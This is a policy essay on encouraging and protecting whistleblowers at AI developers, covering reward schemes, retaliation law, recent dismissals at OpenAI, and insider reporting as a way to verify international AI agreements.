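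A company also has reasons not to report. Kolt and colleagues mentioned damage to its reputation, lawsuits, and the fear that competitors will stay silent. A duty to disclose test results might lead some companies to test less thoroughly. To counter these incentives, they suggested removing companies' names from reports shared with other developers, shielding companies from liability arising from reporting, and punishing false reports. In a voluntary scheme, companies could pay a deposit and get it back gradually if they took part in good faith.

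Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, explained that no general federal rule in the United States requires developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by a model before it causes concrete harm. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. But a company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell the public.

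Even a strict duty on companies would depend partly on insiders. A regulator must discover that a report is false or incomplete before it can punish the company. If the developer in the example did not mention the missing test in its report, officials without access to its computer records would have no reason to ask about it unless an auditor or an employee told them.

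## Retaliation, rewards and the evidence on what makes insiders report

Brundage and colleagues asked in 2018 how well whistleblower protections had worked in other fields. Research on fraud, medicine and securities trading gives a partial answer. Insiders expose a substantial share of serious wrongdoing, employers often punish them for it, and large rewards seem to produce more reports. Researchers know much less about how much legal protection affects the decision to report, because people who stay silent leave few records.

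### An employee's choice

A simple inequality describes the decision. An employee reports a danger if

*a* × *B* + *q* × *R* > *p* × (*L* − *w* × *D*)

On the left, *B* is the dollar value she places on preventing the harm, and *a* is the chance that someone acts on her report. *R* is the reward, and *q* is the chance that she gets it. On the right, *p* is the chance of retaliation, and *L* is what she would lose from it in pay, career and friendships. *D* is what a court would award her, and *w* is the chance that she wins.

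In an invented example, preventing the harm is worth $500,000 to her, and she sees a 30% chance that anyone will act. There is no reward. She expects a 60% chance of retaliation, which would cost her $1 million, and if it happens, a 30% chance of winning $600,000 in court. The left side comes to $150,000 and the right side to $492,000, so she stays silent. The table shows the effect of changing one policy at a time.

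| Policy | What changes | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | $150,000 | $492,000 |
| A competent office receives reports | *a* rises to 80% | $400,000 | $492,000 |
| She can report anonymously | *p* falls to 20% | $150,000 | $164,000 |
| Retaliation is easier to prove | *w* rises to 70% | $150,000 | $348,000 |
| Courts compensate for lost equity | *D* rises to $1 million | $150,000 | $420,000 |
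| The government offers a reward | 10% chance of $1 million | $250,000 | $492,000 |

With these numbers, no single policy is enough, but some pairs are. Combining a competent office with an easier burden of proof gives $400,000 against $348,000, and combining anonymity with a reward gives $250,000 against $164,000.

Employees also differ in how much they care about preventing the harm. Someone who valued it at $2 million would report without any of these policies, and someone who cared little might report only for money. The law mainly influences the people in between.

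### Thirty well-known cases

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied what moved whistleblowers to report. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and the other from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. For each case, they typically spent 90 minutes to three hours reading interviews, news reports and academic work, and recorded answers to 58 questions. When they could not settle the answer for some cases, they gave the result as a range.

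| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| The whistleblower worked for the organisation responsible | At least 90% |
| Moral motives played a part | At least 87% |
| A grudge played a part | At least 33% |
| Money played a part | 27% |
| The whistleblower sought anonymity | 13% |
| The first report went outside the organisation | 50% |
| The last report went outside the organisation | At least 83% |
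| The whistleblower suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| The employer dismissed the whistleblower unjustly | 20–30% |
| The whistleblower received death threats | 13–23% |
| The whistleblower's career suffered | 43–57% |

These people had a median age of 44, at least half had a postgraduate degree, and most of the insiders among them were executives or mid-level employees. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the problem. In 80% of cases the wrongdoing was still going on, so a report could prevent some of the harm.

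At least 43% of them had feared retaliation, at least 47% had felt social pressure, and at least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on what they said. That doubt corresponds to a low *a* in the inequality, which better protection from dismissal does not raise. Ganz and Koch call this doubt the main deterrent to whistleblowing, but the 30 cases are too few, and the ranges too wide, to rank the deterrents.

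Beri and Baker made ten recommendations for an office that would receive reports about AI:

1. Pay whistleblowers a large percentage of the penalty.
2. Set penalties high enough to outweigh what a company gains by breaking the law.
3. Forbid retaliation, and ideally look for it without waiting for a complaint.
4. Offer witness protection to people who receive threats of violence.
5. Accept anonymous reports through a lawyer or an online platform.
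6. Protect whistleblowers' identities with strong cybersecurity.
7. Give the office enough staff and money to process reports well.
8. Publicise the office through press releases and mandatory training.
9. Build trust in it, for example through endorsements from officials and industry leaders.
10. Provide an advice service for people who are unsure whether they have grounds to report.

The sample supports some of these better than others. It consists of people who reported and became known for it, so it can't show what separates them from colleagues who said nothing. To compensate, Beri and Baker noted what they could find about such colleagues, but it was too sparse to publish separately. They acknowledged that famous cases are less likely to involve anonymous whistleblowers. The low share who sought anonymity is therefore weak evidence of how many would want it.

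The figure for moral motives also needs care, because only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them. If almost nobody can earn a reward, most people who report will have some other reason. Those who would have reported for money may have stayed silent and so appear on neither list. Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case to guard against whistleblowers who flattered themselves, but that could not correct for who was in the sample.

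Many of the cases are also unlike a dispute at an AI developer. Governments were responsible in 43% of the cases, and the most common industry was intelligence. Death threats may be a smaller risk for an engineer who reports a missing safety test than for someone who exposes a foreign government. The evidence on retaliation seems more likely to apply to AI developers, since any employer can dismiss, demote or isolate staff.

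### Who uncovers fraud

The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales avoided part of this problem by starting from the frauds. They examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who had exposed each one. Employees had exposed about 17%, the media and industry regulators about 13% each, auditors about 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about 7%. No single group exposed most of the frauds. The sample still leaves out frauds that nobody detected.

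Their results are more modest than the figures AI campaigners usually cite. Ganz and Koch call whistleblower protections extremely effective, based on Katyal's figure of about 40%. That figure matches a 2016 survey of fraud examiners, which counted tips from customers and suppliers as well as employees. It also measures how frauds came to light rather than the effect of the law, since some of those people would have spoken up without legal protection.

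Dyck, Morse and Zingales found stronger evidence for rewards. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company that has defrauded the federal government and keep a share of what the government recovers. The Act covers much of American health care because the government pays for it. Employees exposed about 41% of the frauds in health care, against about 14% in other industries. The comparison is observational, and false medical bills may be easier for staff to recognise than false accounts. But the gap is large and in the direction the inequality predicts.

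In about four-fifths of the same study's cases with a named employee, the person reported being fired, quitting under pressure or losing responsibilities. Beri and Baker found a lower rate, but the two studies defined retaliation differently.

### Results from the securities regulator's programme

Congress created the SEC's reward programme in 2010. When someone's original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the programme pays that person 10–30% of them. Beri and Baker write that the programme recovered more than $4 billion between 2010 and 2023. Tips grew from about 3,000 in 2012 to almost 25,000 in 2024. The early numbers may have been low because few people had heard of the programme.

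In 2024 the SEC paid awards to only 47 people, about one for every 500 tips it received that year. This ratio is a poor measure of a tip's chance of success, because awards usually relate to tips from earlier years and two people sent more than half of the 2024 tips. But with so few awards, an employee cannot count on being paid. The volume of tips is also a burden on the SEC. Critics cited by Beri and Baker estimate that 30 to 50 staff sift them, which works out at 500 or more tips each in a year like 2024.

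The $4 billion does not measure what the rewards achieved, because the SEC would have discovered some of the violations anyway and some of the whistleblowers would have reported without a reward. Better evidence would come from comparing similar frauds with and without a reward on offer, as the health care figures roughly do.

### When money discourages reporting

Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel tested incentives for reporting in an experiment that Katyal cited in her argument about AI. They described illegal conduct at work to more than 2,000 employees and asked them whether they would report it. Different groups read about different legal rules, including a reward, protection from retaliation, a duty to report, and a penalty for failing to report.

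In survey answers about imaginary cases, rewards mattered most when people did not find the conduct very offensive. When the conduct outraged them, offering money added little and could reduce their willingness to report, especially if the sum was small. Psychologists call this crowding out: people offered payment come to see reporting as a transaction rather than a moral act, and judge it by the amount offered. People may be less willing to report at work than they say they would be in a survey.

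The inequality can include this effect. Suppose the government offers the employee in the first example a 5% chance of $200,000, which is worth $10,000 to her. If the offer makes reporting feel mercenary and lowers *B* by a tenth, the left side loses $15,000 and gains $10,000, so she becomes slightly less likely to report. A 10% chance of $1 million would add $100,000, far more than the $15,000 lost.

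Beri and Baker considered the objection and still favoured rewards. They cite a review by the economist Niklas Wallmeier, who found that rewards increase reporting in experiments but that the evidence conflicts on whether they crowd out moral motives. They also cite a study of 26 people who had reported fraud by pharmaceutical companies. These whistleblowers could claim 15–25% of the money recovered, yet they named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives. Their answers suggest that the prospect of money had not removed their moral reasons, though they may not have described their motives accurately.

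For AI, the experiment suggests using rewards selectively. Most engineers would probably be alarmed to learn that a model could help kill thousands of people, and they would need protection and someone competent to report to more than payment. Regulators also depend on accurate safety documents, but an incomplete one is unlikely to outrage anyone, so a reward might do more to encourage that kind of report.

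### How large a reward

In the economist Yehonatan Givati's theoretical analysis, the best reward rises with what the company gains by breaking the law and what the whistleblower loses by reporting it. Beri and Baker expect both to be unusually high in AI, where a company may gain a lead over its rivals and a whistleblower may give up a very lucrative career in a small, close-knit industry. They therefore suggest paying whistleblowers a larger share of penalties than the SEC's 10–30%, unless the penalties are so large that the usual share is enough.

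Penalties under current law are small. California's SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year. A reward of 30 per cent of the maximum penalty would be $300,000, less than seven months' pay, and an employee could not be sure of getting it. Neither SB 53 nor S.1792, the whistleblower bill before Congress, provides a reward.

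A reward also has to be smaller than the penalty. If a company paid a fine of $10 million and the whistleblower received $12 million, the two could agree to break the law, report it and share the extra $2 million.

Critics worry that rewards will attract false reports. Beri and Baker answer that false reports do little damage unless they succeed. Their reasoning, which follows Givati's, can be written as a condition for a company to obey the law:

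*G* < *F* × (*d* − *e*)

Here *G* is what the company gains from the violation, *F* is the fine, *d* is the chance of a fine if it breaks the law, and *e* is the chance of a fine if it obeys. Suppose skipping a safety test lets a company release a model a month early, which is worth $50 million, and *d* is 40% and *e* is 5%. To deter the company, the fine would have to exceed about $143 million. If careless officials let *e* rise to 30%, the fine would have to exceed $500 million, because an innocent company would be almost as likely to pay as a guilty one. The SEC receives thousands of useless tips a year without fining companies over them. But even a false report that officials reject takes their time and may force a company to answer questions.

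### Proposals for AI

Beri and Baker's office would serve the whole industry. They want it to help enforce American export controls on AI chips as well as domestic safety rules. Smuggling suits a reward programme because it is plainly illegal and officials can trace the chips and the payments. They would consider excluding auditors and others who already have strong reasons to find violations. They advise legislators to expand such a programme gradually, since companies might cite generous rewards as a reason to resist audits.

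Other authors have put protection first. *Silicon Sentinels* (2025), by Jason Green-Lowe and two co-authors, proposes using whistleblower protections to reduce the information asymmetry between AI developers and the government. Ganz and Koch recommend extensive compensation for people who suffer retaliation but no reward for reporting.

*Certified Safe* (2024) treats whistleblowers as part of a system of official approval modelled on how American regulators certify aircraft. A developer would need permission before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. During training, the regulator would set specific requirements, and the developer would have to pass experiments on each of them before releasing the model. One of the main difficulties *Certified Safe* identifies is that a company could use a model without approval, for instance inside its own offices. Many employees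 would know about this, but outsiders would struggle to notice it. The proposal therefore calls for stronger federal whistleblower protections before such a system starts.

### Who pays when nothing has gone wrong

Paying whistleblowers a share of the penalty works well for fraud, because the fraud has usually happened by the time anyone reports it. A warning about AI is most useful before any harm occurs, when there may be no penalty to share.

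Two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a letter from members of Congress described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. California sued OpenAI after the attack, and the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

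Suppose California had paid whistleblowers a share of penalties, and the two employees had also warned the state. If officials had ignored them, the attack would have gone ahead, and the employees might now be in line for part of the penalty. If officials had acted and OpenAI had improved its monitoring, there would probably have been no attack or lawsuit, and so no reward for the employees whose warning prevented them.

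Legislators can reduce this problem by penalising companies for skipping precautions. A large developer in California that omits a test promised in its safety framework is already liable to a penalty, even if the model turns out to be harmless. That penalty could fund a reward. Under the system in *Certified Safe*, training a large model without permission would be a violation in itself. But these penalties would not cover dangers that break no rule, such as a model that the company's framework allows it to release despite an alarming test result.

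The money to reward warnings about those dangers would have to come from elsewhere. A government could charge every frontier developer an annual fee and use it to pay for useful warnings. The SEC already pays its awards from a separate fund, although each award still depends on a penalty in that case.

Someone would then have to decide which warnings deserved payment, without a court's finding to rely on. A panel of technical experts could pay for reports that were specific, new to the regulator and led to a change, such as a repeated test or a delayed release. This would reward prevention, but the panel would need access to the company's records to know what had changed. It would also need a rule for safety testers, whose employers already pay them to find dangers. A tester who could earn a large sum by reporting a problem to the panel would have a reason to do so before telling the colleague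 who could fix it. Requiring testers to raise problems internally first, unless they had good reason not to, would remove most of that temptation.

A cheaper option is to pay only for losses. The fund could cover the salary and legal costs of an employee who was dismissed after a credible report, and recover the money from the company if she won her case. She would no longer have to finance months of litigation herself.

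### How an employee proves retaliation

The result of a retaliation case often depends on what each side has to prove. Ganz and Koch recommend the two-step rule in the 2009 stimulus act, which shifts most of the burden of proof to the employer. California applies this rule under both section 1102.5 of the Labor Code and SB 53.

Suppose the engineer tells the Attorney General on 1 March that her company released a model without a promised test, and the company dismisses her on 15 April for opening computer records she did not need for her work. She did open them, which is how she knew about the test. Under a stricter rule, she would have to prove that the company would have kept her if she had not reported, and she would probably lose. Under the two-step rule, she only has to show that the report played some part in her dismissal. The company must then show convincingly that it would have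 dismissed anyone who opened those records, which would be difficult if several colleagues had opened them and kept their jobs.

A California law of 2023, SB 497, also helps her. If an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report of a violation, courts presume retaliation until the employer offers a legitimate reason. The engineer lost her job after 45 days, so the presumption applies. If the company had waited until July, the presumption would not apply, though she could still use other evidence. An employer can therefore avoid the presumption by waiting, but it has to keep an unwanted employee in the meantime.

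SB 53 does not include the presumption for safety staff who report a danger that involves no violation of law. The European Union's directive has a presumption without the 90-day limit. Once a person shows that she made a report and then suffered a disadvantage, the employer has to justify its actions.

SB 53 is stronger on urgent relief. A covered employee can ask a court for a temporary order, for example to stop a dismissal, by showing reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The order stays in force during an appeal. Ganz and Koch want every AI whistleblower law to include this. An order that keeps an employee in her job may help her more than compensation, because she keeps her salary, shares and access to colleagues while the case continues.

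### Equity, visas and private arbitration

Compensation for retaliation can fall well short of what an employee at an AI company loses. Equity makes up 44–57% of an Anthropic engineer's pay, according to data cited by Ganz and Koch. If an engineer earned $557,000 a year, half of it in equity, and waited a year for a ruling, an award of lost salary alone would give her about $279,000, half of what she lost. She would also miss any rise in the value of shares she had not yet earned. Ganz and Koch think existing case law would probably let her recover equity, but they want statutes to say so, because employees need to be sure of this when deciding whether to report. They also favour doubling lost pay, as the Dodd-Frank Act does for people who report to the SEC. S.1792 would do the same for AI whistleblowers.

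Many employees of American AI companies are not citizens, and being fired may also end their right to stay in the country. People on the most common visa for skilled workers usually have 60 days to find another sponsor, while a retaliation case can last years. Ganz and Koch recommend letting whistleblowers stay temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe what they reported. Only Congress could allow this, since states don't control immigration. Beri and Baker would also offer visas to informants abroad, who might know about smuggled chips.

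Many employment contracts send disputes to private arbitration, where there is no jury and the public learns little. Sarbanes-Oxley forbids this for the retaliation cases it covers, and S.1792 would do so for AI companies. States have less freedom to do this. In 2023 a federal appeals court blocked a California law that barred employers from requiring workers to accept arbitration as a condition of employment, holding that it conflicted with federal arbitration law. California may therefore be unable to guarantee that an AI whistleblower can take her case to court, even if state law gives her strong rights.

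Ganz and Koch doubt that compensation alone will deter companies with billions of dollars in revenue. They would set fines as a proportion of revenue and make managers who retaliate criminally liable. It is already a federal crime to retaliate against people who give law enforcement truthful information about a federal offence. Personal liability would probably deter managers more than a fine their company could easily afford. It might also make them afraid to dismiss a whistleblower for genuine misconduct, so prosecutors should have to prove that the manager meant to punish the whistleblower for reporting.

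### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The two sides disagree about why.

OpenAI said it had parted ways with the three safety researchers after "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details of the violations, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. The company had reason to worry about leaks, because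 the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room.

The researchers deny having shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. Each described a different background to the decision:

- Korbak said the company told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, the evaluation organisation that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job.
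- Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared.
- Wang said that she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could still see because of an IT error, and had reported it within minutes.

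Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah in the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, adds that Balesni was told he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". The article is sharply critical of OpenAI and points out that the company had promised, days before the dismissals, to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

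According to Constantin's account of the congressional letter, OpenAI also looked at the researchers' personal phones and saw that their Signal conversations with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, were set to delete messages automatically. The setting could have served to hide a leak, but many people use it for ordinary privacy. Because the messages are gone, the outcome of a lawsuit could depend on who has the burden of proof. The missing messages would hurt the researchers if they had to prove that they had leaked nothing, but would hurt OpenAI if it had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

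The researchers would reach that stage only if they had made a protected report. California's laws protect reports to government bodies, superiors and certain colleagues. METR and Redwood Research are private organisations, so talking to them would probably not qualify, even for an employee whose job required it. The researchers would have a better claim if they had also reported a violation of law to a superior and could connect that report to their dismissal. For covered employees, the report could instead be about a catastrophic danger. Legislators could close part of this gap by protecting what employees tell an evaluator that their company has appointed.

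A former engineer at xAI has filed a lawsuit claiming that the company fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety, bias and other risks of its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. His claims are so far only allegations, but a lawsuit, unlike a public argument, can force a company to produce documents.

On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI about its dismissal of three researchers. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified firing them. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked it to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information.

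The first of those questions also matters to the researchers' former colleagues. The three said they feared that the dismissals had already made staff less willing to disagree openly about safety. That could happen even if the dismissals were justified, because employees who don't know what the researchers did wrong can't tell which conversations could get them fired. Some will raise their estimate of *p* and avoid outside evaluators. OpenAI could reduce this effect, without revealing any model designs, by telling staff what kind of information the researchers had mishandled and how to share safety findings with evaluators in future.

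## Insiders as a check on international agreements

If governments agree to limit AI development, each will want to know whether the others are keeping the agreement. Most proposals for verifying this rely on tracking chips, measuring power use and inspecting data centres. Someone who knows about a secret breach could also report it. They may have to inform a foreign government or an international body, because their own government may be the one cheating.

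### Rotblat's societal verification

The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who later won the Nobel Peace Prize, developed this idea for a treaty to abolish nuclear weapons. His *Societal Verification* (1993) argued that technical methods could verify a reduction to a few per cent of existing arsenals, but not a complete ban. For other weapons, catching 90–95% of violations was generally acceptable. Under a nuclear ban, a state that hid even a few bombs could blackmail other states, so verification would have to catch nearly every violation.

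Rotblat wanted every country in the treaty to pass a law giving citizens the right and the duty to report suspected breaches to an international authority. Telling foreigners about a secret weapons project would then be lawful instead of treasonable. Scientists would also keep a register of their colleagues, since a physicist who changed jobs and stopped publishing might have joined a secret project.

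The idea was already more than thirty years old. Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn had wanted the United Nations to reward informants and arrange asylum for them and their families. In 1961 Leo Szilard suggested a tax-free award of $1 million. The accused government would pay it and get the money back if the information proved wrong. Rotblat was wary of rewards because they might encourage false reports.

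He based his hopes partly on a 1958 poll in six countries. In each country, at least half of respondents said they would report a secret attempt to make nuclear weapons. Scientists and engineers were the most willing, at 84%, compared with 69% of everyone else. But respondents risked nothing by answering, and all six countries were democracies.

Campaigners later included citizen reporting and a right of asylum in a draft treaty, the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, as TRANSCEND's *Protecting Whistleblowers* describes. A US State Department speech, *New Partnerships for Combating the Threat of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, also took up Rotblat's idea.

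### Vanunu and Pasechnik

The best-known nuclear whistleblower is Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician who revealed details of Israel's weapons programme to the British press in 1986. Israeli agents lured him from Britain to Italy, drugged him and abducted him. After a secret trial he served 18 years in prison, nearly 12 of them in solitary confinement.

Vanunu showed that a single technician can expose one of a state's most closely guarded projects. But Israel had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so his disclosures revealed no breach of it, and no treaty body could act on them. Being abroad did not protect him. Israel is also a democracy, the kind of country where Rotblat expected reporting to work best.

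Biological weapons offer a closer parallel. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning them, which had no inspections, but secretly built a weapons programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it. Insiders in dictatorships do sometimes speak, but when Pasechnik did, the programme had been running for more than a decade and employed tens of thousands of people.

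### How much weight the AI studies give insiders

In 2018, Dafoe included whistleblowers in a list of domestic arrangements, but did not connect them with treaties or mention them in his discussion of how countries might avoid or end an AI race. He expected countries to cooperate more readily if compliance was "easily, publicly, and rapidly verifiable", and hoped that technical research would make compliance easier to verify for AI. One model he considered was an international agency that would rule on violations and authorise sanctions. Such an agency would need evidence, and insiders could supply some of it.

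Later studies treat whistleblowing as one way to verify international AI agreements. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, include whistleblowers among ten ways to detect forbidden training runs or data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year, whereas most of the other methods they examine need years of research first. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six "largely independent" layers of checks. Three rely on technology (security features in chips, taps on the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use) and three on people (whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying).

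The most sceptical study, *Verification for International AI Governance* by Harack, Trager and colleagues, also appeared in July 2025. It bases verification mainly on hardware that both sides have checked.

| Study | How insiders would report | Weight given to them |
|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Secure anonymous channels, perhaps with regular interviews | One of ten methods, none of them foolproof |
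| Scher and Thiergart | Channels that withstand intense state surveillance | "Likely a key part" of verification, especially if countries need it soon |
| Baker and colleagues | Regular visits to a building that the other side secures | One of six layers, with unclear effectiveness |
| Harack and colleagues | Regular visits to a neutral site | Useful in open settings, but not for militaries or secret state projects |

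Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower reward programme as a precedent. It is a weak precedent for checking international agreements, because the commission can fine the companies it investigates and the informants have their own government's support.

### What insiders can see

Suppose two countries agree to declare every training run above a certain size, and a company disguises a larger run as several small jobs in different data centres. Sensors may show nothing unusual, because each job looks permissible, but the engineer who combines the results knows what they are for.

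An employee may be able to expose a breach without knowing that there is one. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees privately read what their company has declared about their own work. If the company has declared that a team spent the spring on weather forecasting, a member of the team can say whether that is true.

Different people would be in a position to notice different breaches. Builders, electricians, chip suppliers and finance staff might know about a hidden data centre. Tampering with the monitoring equipment might require experts in hardware security, and there are few of them. One academic whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that the United States has 100 to 200, including graduate students. Inspectors could therefore try to give most of the leading experts a chance to report.

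Scher and Thiergart point out that insiders can also say whether a developer is following a loosely worded safety commitment, while many technical methods can check only narrow claims.

Insiders may also give earlier warning than chip monitors. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that discovering a forbidden training run after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". A monitor attached to a chip detects nothing until the chip starts work, but an employee could report the plan months earlier.

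### Reporting under surveillance

Ordinary anonymous reporting channels may fail against a determined state. Baker and colleagues note that tools such as Tor, which hides the source of internet traffic, do not protect someone whose computer is compromised or who is being watched on camera. They would instead have companies regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building under the other country's control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the company could not tell who had reported something.

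Harack and colleagues describe a version that reveals even less. Each visitor would give a single yes-or-no answer, and both countries would see only the combined results. This protects the individual, but inspectors would learn very little from a lone "yes" about where to look.

All these visits need the cooperation of the country under suspicion. Wasil and colleagues group whistleblowers with satellites as methods that countries can use without such cooperation. That is true of a defector who reaches an embassy, but the regular interviews they suggest for employees whose government blocks other contact would need that government's cooperation.

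A whistleblower may need to leave the country. Scher and Thiergart propose guaranteed asylum, and Harack and colleagues consider permanent sanctuary in a non-aligned country for the whistleblower and family. Existing refugee law may not protect them, because it covers persecution for reasons such as political opinion, and a court might regard a prison sentence for revealing state secrets as ordinary punishment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty built around the United States and China, notes that governments may need a further agreement to make AI whistleblowing a recognised ground for asylum. A whistleblower might also want bodyguards, since Israeli agents abducted Vanunu while he was abroad.

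### How many people have to know

The case for relying on insiders is strongest when a secret needs many people to keep it. If *n* people know about a breach, and each independently has a chance *r* of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

Baker and colleagues counted the people whom developers publicly credited with building three large models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. The table shows the formula's results for these numbers and for two smaller groups.

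| People who know | *P* if each has a 1% chance | *P* if each has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 287 | 94% | 25% |
| 529 | Over 99% | 41% |
| 1,254 | Over 99% | 71% |

When hundreds of people work on a project, even a tiny chance that each will report a violation adds up to a much larger chance that someone will. This assumes that each person decides independently, but colleagues on a secret project don't, because they work under the same rules, hear the same threats, and may all have passed the same loyalty test.

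Suppose there is a 50% chance that the government has frightened everyone into silence. If it hasn't, each of the 287 people has a 2% chance of reporting. The average chance per person is still 1%, but the chance that anyone reports falls from 94% to about 50%. Adding more people can't raise it above 50%, because half the time nobody will report. The Soviet weapons programme lasted as long as it did partly because fear affected everyone, and partly because many of its workers probably knew too little to report.

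The same problem affects combinations of checks. Harack and colleagues give an example in which a cheat has a 20% chance of evading one check and a 5% chance of evading another. If the checks are independent, the chance of evading both is 1%. If whatever defeats the stronger check also defeats the weaker one, the chance is 5%. Three of Baker and colleagues' six layers depend at least partly on what staff reveal, so a government that picks a small, loyal team may weaken all three at once.

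### When the government is cheating

The risk to an insider depends greatly on who is hiding the breach. If a company is deceiving its government, that government has good reason to want the report, and domestic whistleblower laws may apply. If the government runs the project, disclosure is usually a crime. An American can lawfully take classified concerns to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, but not to a foreign inspector. In China, passing state secrets to foreigners can carry the death penalty.

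Rotblat proposed solving the legal problem by writing the right to report into the treaty and into national law. Honest officials could then report violations without becoming criminals. But a government willing to break the treaty might well ignore the law protecting people who report it. Harack and colleagues point out that such a government could hide the project from anyone who attends the visits, or privately threaten employees' families. They think other countries probably have no way to verify that it is doing neither.

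Rotblat was more hopeful. He argued that a dictatorship that joined the treaty would have to accept international monitoring offices on its territory, where citizens could report, and that a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation. But he assumed that countries would by then trust one another enough to negotiate a complete ban. An AI agreement between the United States and China might have to work without that trust.

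American engineers would probably be freer to speak than Chinese ones, so a whistleblower scheme would expose American breaches more readily than Chinese breaches. American negotiators might therefore demand stronger technical checks in return.

Both governments would worry about espionage too. Daley warns that every additional measure of assurance may reveal something of strategic value. He is writing about monitoring computers, but the problem is greater with people, because an engineer may know how the whole model works and so could reveal more than the few numbers a power meter produces. Baker and colleagues propose that the two sides agree in advance on what employees may disclose, and that employees be barred from handing over models, data or code outside a secure system.

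### False reports

A rival could plant a false report to embarrass a government or gain access to a sensitive site. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials relied on a defector known as Curveball, who later admitted that he had invented his story about mobile biological weapons laboratories.

Rotblat would have disregarded anonymous reports and considered punishing deliberate lies. But people in the most repressive countries need anonymity most. Baker and colleagues suggest paying rewards only after independent confirmation. This discourages people who invent stories for money, but it does not deter a foreign intelligence service.

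The safest course is to treat a report as a reason to inspect. Suppose 50 of 1,000 projects break the agreement, and insiders report about half of these but also falsely report about 5% of the other 950. That makes 25 true reports and about 48 false ones, so only about a third of the reports are correct. A one-in-three chance of a violation is enough to justify an inspection, but far too low to justify sanctions.

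### Whether a modest chance of exposure deters

An imperfect scheme may still prevent cheating. Rotblat thought a government would hesitate if its own citizens might expose it before it had gained anything. Suppose that cheating brings a gain *G* if it stays secret and a loss *L* if someone exposes it. On average, cheating doesn't pay if the chance of exposure is greater than

*G* / (*G* + *L*)

If a government would lose three times as much from being caught as it would gain from cheating, a 25% chance of exposure is enough to deter it. But if it expects cheating to bring a permanent lead in AI worth four times the penalty, the chance has to exceed 80%. Insiders are therefore more likely to deter cheating for a temporary advantage than cheating for a permanent lead.

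Insiders can also make cheating harder even if none of them reports it. As Wasil and colleagues note, the obvious way to evade this check is to tighten secrecy and keep the organisation small. A government that does so may have to leave out some of its best researchers and work more slowly.

Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that AI could reduce the number of people a large project needs. AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers, so a secret project could probably manage with fewer engineers than are credited on GPT-4 or Gemini. It would still need people to build and maintain its data centres, and officials to give the order to breach the agreement.
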